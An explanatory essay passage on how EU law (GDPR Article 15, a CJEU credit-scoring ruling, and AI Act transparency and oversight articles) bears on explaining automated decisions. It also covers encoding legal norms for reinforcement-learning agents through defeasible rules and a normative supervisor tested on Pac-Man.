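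Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had relied on the company's automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

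The court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", even if the system is complex. In its digest of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union adds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore couldn't comply by handing over a network's weights, and probably couldn't by handing over a readable policy with 300 rules.

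Post-hoc explanations that only approximate a model may fail to describe what was "actually applied." If a network relied on the customer's address but the explanation mentions only her unpaid bills, the company has not described what it applied. The problem Rudin raises with such explanations is then also a legal one.

However, the court also accepted that a national court may be satisfied if the company tells the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can do this even with an opaque model. Suppose a network gives her a score of 480 and the operator requires 500. If the company reruns the network with the June bill paid and the score rises to 510, it can truthfully tell her that she would have got the contract had she paid that bill, without anyone knowing how the network calculates the score.

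The weakness is that several changes may reverse the decision, and the company chooses which to report. If the score would also rise to 515 at a different address, a customer who hears only about the bill can't challenge the use of her address. Accepting an explanation that mentions only the bill would be a poor reading of the ruling, since she is entitled to know which data the company used.

Companies can't avoid the duty by claiming trade secrecy. They must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

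### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit assessment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Three articles matter most. Under Article 13, the organisation that uses a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output (European Commission's *Article 13*). Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override or stop the system while it is in use. Under Article 86, people can ask the organisation that made a decision about them to explain the AI's role and the main elements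 of the decision (European Commission's *Article 86*).

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The position in December 2026 is:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
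| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 has applied since August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then. Systems already on the market at that point stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that regularly retrains an RL policy would have to work out whether new weights count as a significant design change.

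The right to an explanation also doesn't cover two of the three fields in the argument. Article 86 applies only to the uses in Annex III, so if a sepsis dosing system counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, the patient's family can't use the article to demand an explanation, though other laws may help them. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle legislation, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't apply to them directly.

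These provisions require information that people can understand and use, but they do not require an interpretable model, so a company may try to extract that information from an opaque network. A short, readable policy would make this information easier to provide, because the rule that produced a decision also explains it.

How much transparency Article 13 requires in practice will depend heavily on technical standards, most of which don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

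### Rules with exceptions, and duties after a breach

An agent that has to obey the law needs rules it can apply while it acts. The safe-distance rule for cars had to be changed to allow for another car cutting in. Legal rules have many such exceptions, and rewriting a formula for each one soon makes the formula unreadable.

*Defeasible* rules are a neater solution. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, much as "birds usually fly" gives way to "penguins don't". Take a version of Pac-Man with a blue and an orange ghost, where Pac-Man can eat a ghost while it is scared. A general ban with one exception could read

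r₁: scared(G) ⇒ forbidden to eat G

r₂: scared(G), orange(G) ⇒ permitted to eat G

r₂ > r₁

Both rules apply to the orange ghost, which would be a contradiction in ordinary logic. The last line makes r₂ stronger, so Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost. Only r₁ applies to the blue ghost, so Pac-Man may not eat it. A lawyer could add another exception later without changing either rule.

Law also contains duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty. Drivers must not damage a parked car, but a driver who does so must leave their details. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty* obligations and have studied them for decades. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which proposes a way to build agents that follow norms, cites work on them from 1994. These obligations are hard to express in logics that define a duty as whatever happens in an ideal world. Nobody damages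 a car in an ideal world, so such a logic gives no good account of what a driver must do after damaging one.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses *weak constraints*, conditions that a solution may break at a cost. Suppose damaging the car costs 10 and failing to leave details afterwards costs another 5:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| No damage | 0 |
| Damage, details left | 10 |
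| Damage, no details left | 15 |

The best outcome is to avoid an accident, but once one has happened, the best remaining option is to leave contact details. A worst-case shield can't provide this guidance, because its algorithm only works out how to stay away from forbidden states, not what to do in one.

### Teaching Pac-Man not to eat ghosts

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori used defeasible rules to build a *normative supervisor*, a component that checks an RL agent's moves against a set of norms. It translates the current state and the norms into defeasible logic, and the theorem prover SPINdle determines which moves comply. The agent then takes the compliant move with the highest Q-value. If no move complies, the supervisor selects the least bad one.

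The supervisor was tested on a "vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat any ghost, and a "vegetarian" one, which must not eat the blue ghost. Eating ghosts earns points, so these norms conflict with the reward. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* rebuilds the supervisor with its own encoding and also forbids Pac-Man from standing still where a ghost could run into it.

Suppose a scared blue ghost is to the north, a scared orange one is to the east, and there is a dot to the west. With invented Q-values, the supervisor's verdicts are:

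| Move | Q-value | Vegan | Vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 210 | forbidden | forbidden |
| East | 205 | forbidden | allowed |
| West | 12 | allowed | allowed |
| Stop | 5 | forbidden | forbidden |

Without a supervisor, the agent goes north and eats the blue ghost. With a supervisor, the vegetarian agent goes east and the vegan agent goes west. All three use the same network, so switching between the diets requires no retraining.

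In the test of the rebuilt supervisor, the agent trained on 250 games and both versions were evaluated on 1,000 more. All 1,000 started from the same state, so the test was less varied than a reader might expect from that many games. Even with the extra rule, Pac-Man may eat a ghost. A supervisor that checks one move at a time can let Pac-Man walk into a dead end where every remaining move breaks a norm, whereas a shield that looks several steps ahead might keep it out. Supervisors can express richer rules than ordinary shields but may detect problems later.

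A follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), also uses the supervisor during training, to decide which moves to punish. Its agent stores Q-values in a table and couldn't handle the full game, so it plays a miniature version with one ghost. These experiments show that an RL agent can work with legal-style rules, but they are much simpler than driving under a traffic code with hundreds of provisions.

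### Words that resist definition

The follow-up study gives Pac-Man a more abstract duty, to be "benevolent" at all times. A theorem prover can't apply that word without further rules that connect it to the game. These rules classify eating a person as not benevolent and specify which moves count as eating the ghost. Under such a definition, Pac-Man would still count as benevolent if it chased the ghost forever without catching it.

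Real law has the same difficulty with terms such as "reasonable care", "undue delay" and "good faith". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but might not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Nobody can list in advance everything that might make a driver's conduct unreasonable, so no fixed predicate will match the legal term in every case.

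Agents can avoid many of these terms. Speed limits and red lights are precise, and engineers can replace "a reasonable distance" with a formula such as the one that gave 51 metres. A formula that gives a generous distance keeps a car within the law most of the time. But a car that follows it in every traffic jam may obstruct other drivers, and on ice the distance may still be too short.

Defeasible rules let lawyers work more gradually, starting with a rough definition and adding an exception whenever a court decides a new kind of case. Courts develop the law in much the same way. However, the agent gets each new kind of case wrong until someone complains, and in driving the complaint may follow an injury.

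Developers could also train a network on past judgments to decide whether conduct was reasonable, or ask a language model. Either would cover far more situations than a hand-written definition. But people could then read the rule "a driver who fails to take reasonable care is liable" without being able to see how the model decides whether care was reasonable, which is what settles the case. The same problem arises when a readable braking rule depends on an opaque pedestrian detector.

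Human judges can't define "reasonable" either, but they can name the facts that mattered, compare them with earlier cases and let a higher court review the result. A system could sensibly apply the clear rules and pass doubtful cases to a person who can do this. This works better for a credit application, which can wait a day, than for a car that has half a second to react. The system must also recognise which cases are doubtful. A program enforcing a ban on vehicles in a park would classify a bicycle as a clear case if its definition of "vehicle" included bicycles.
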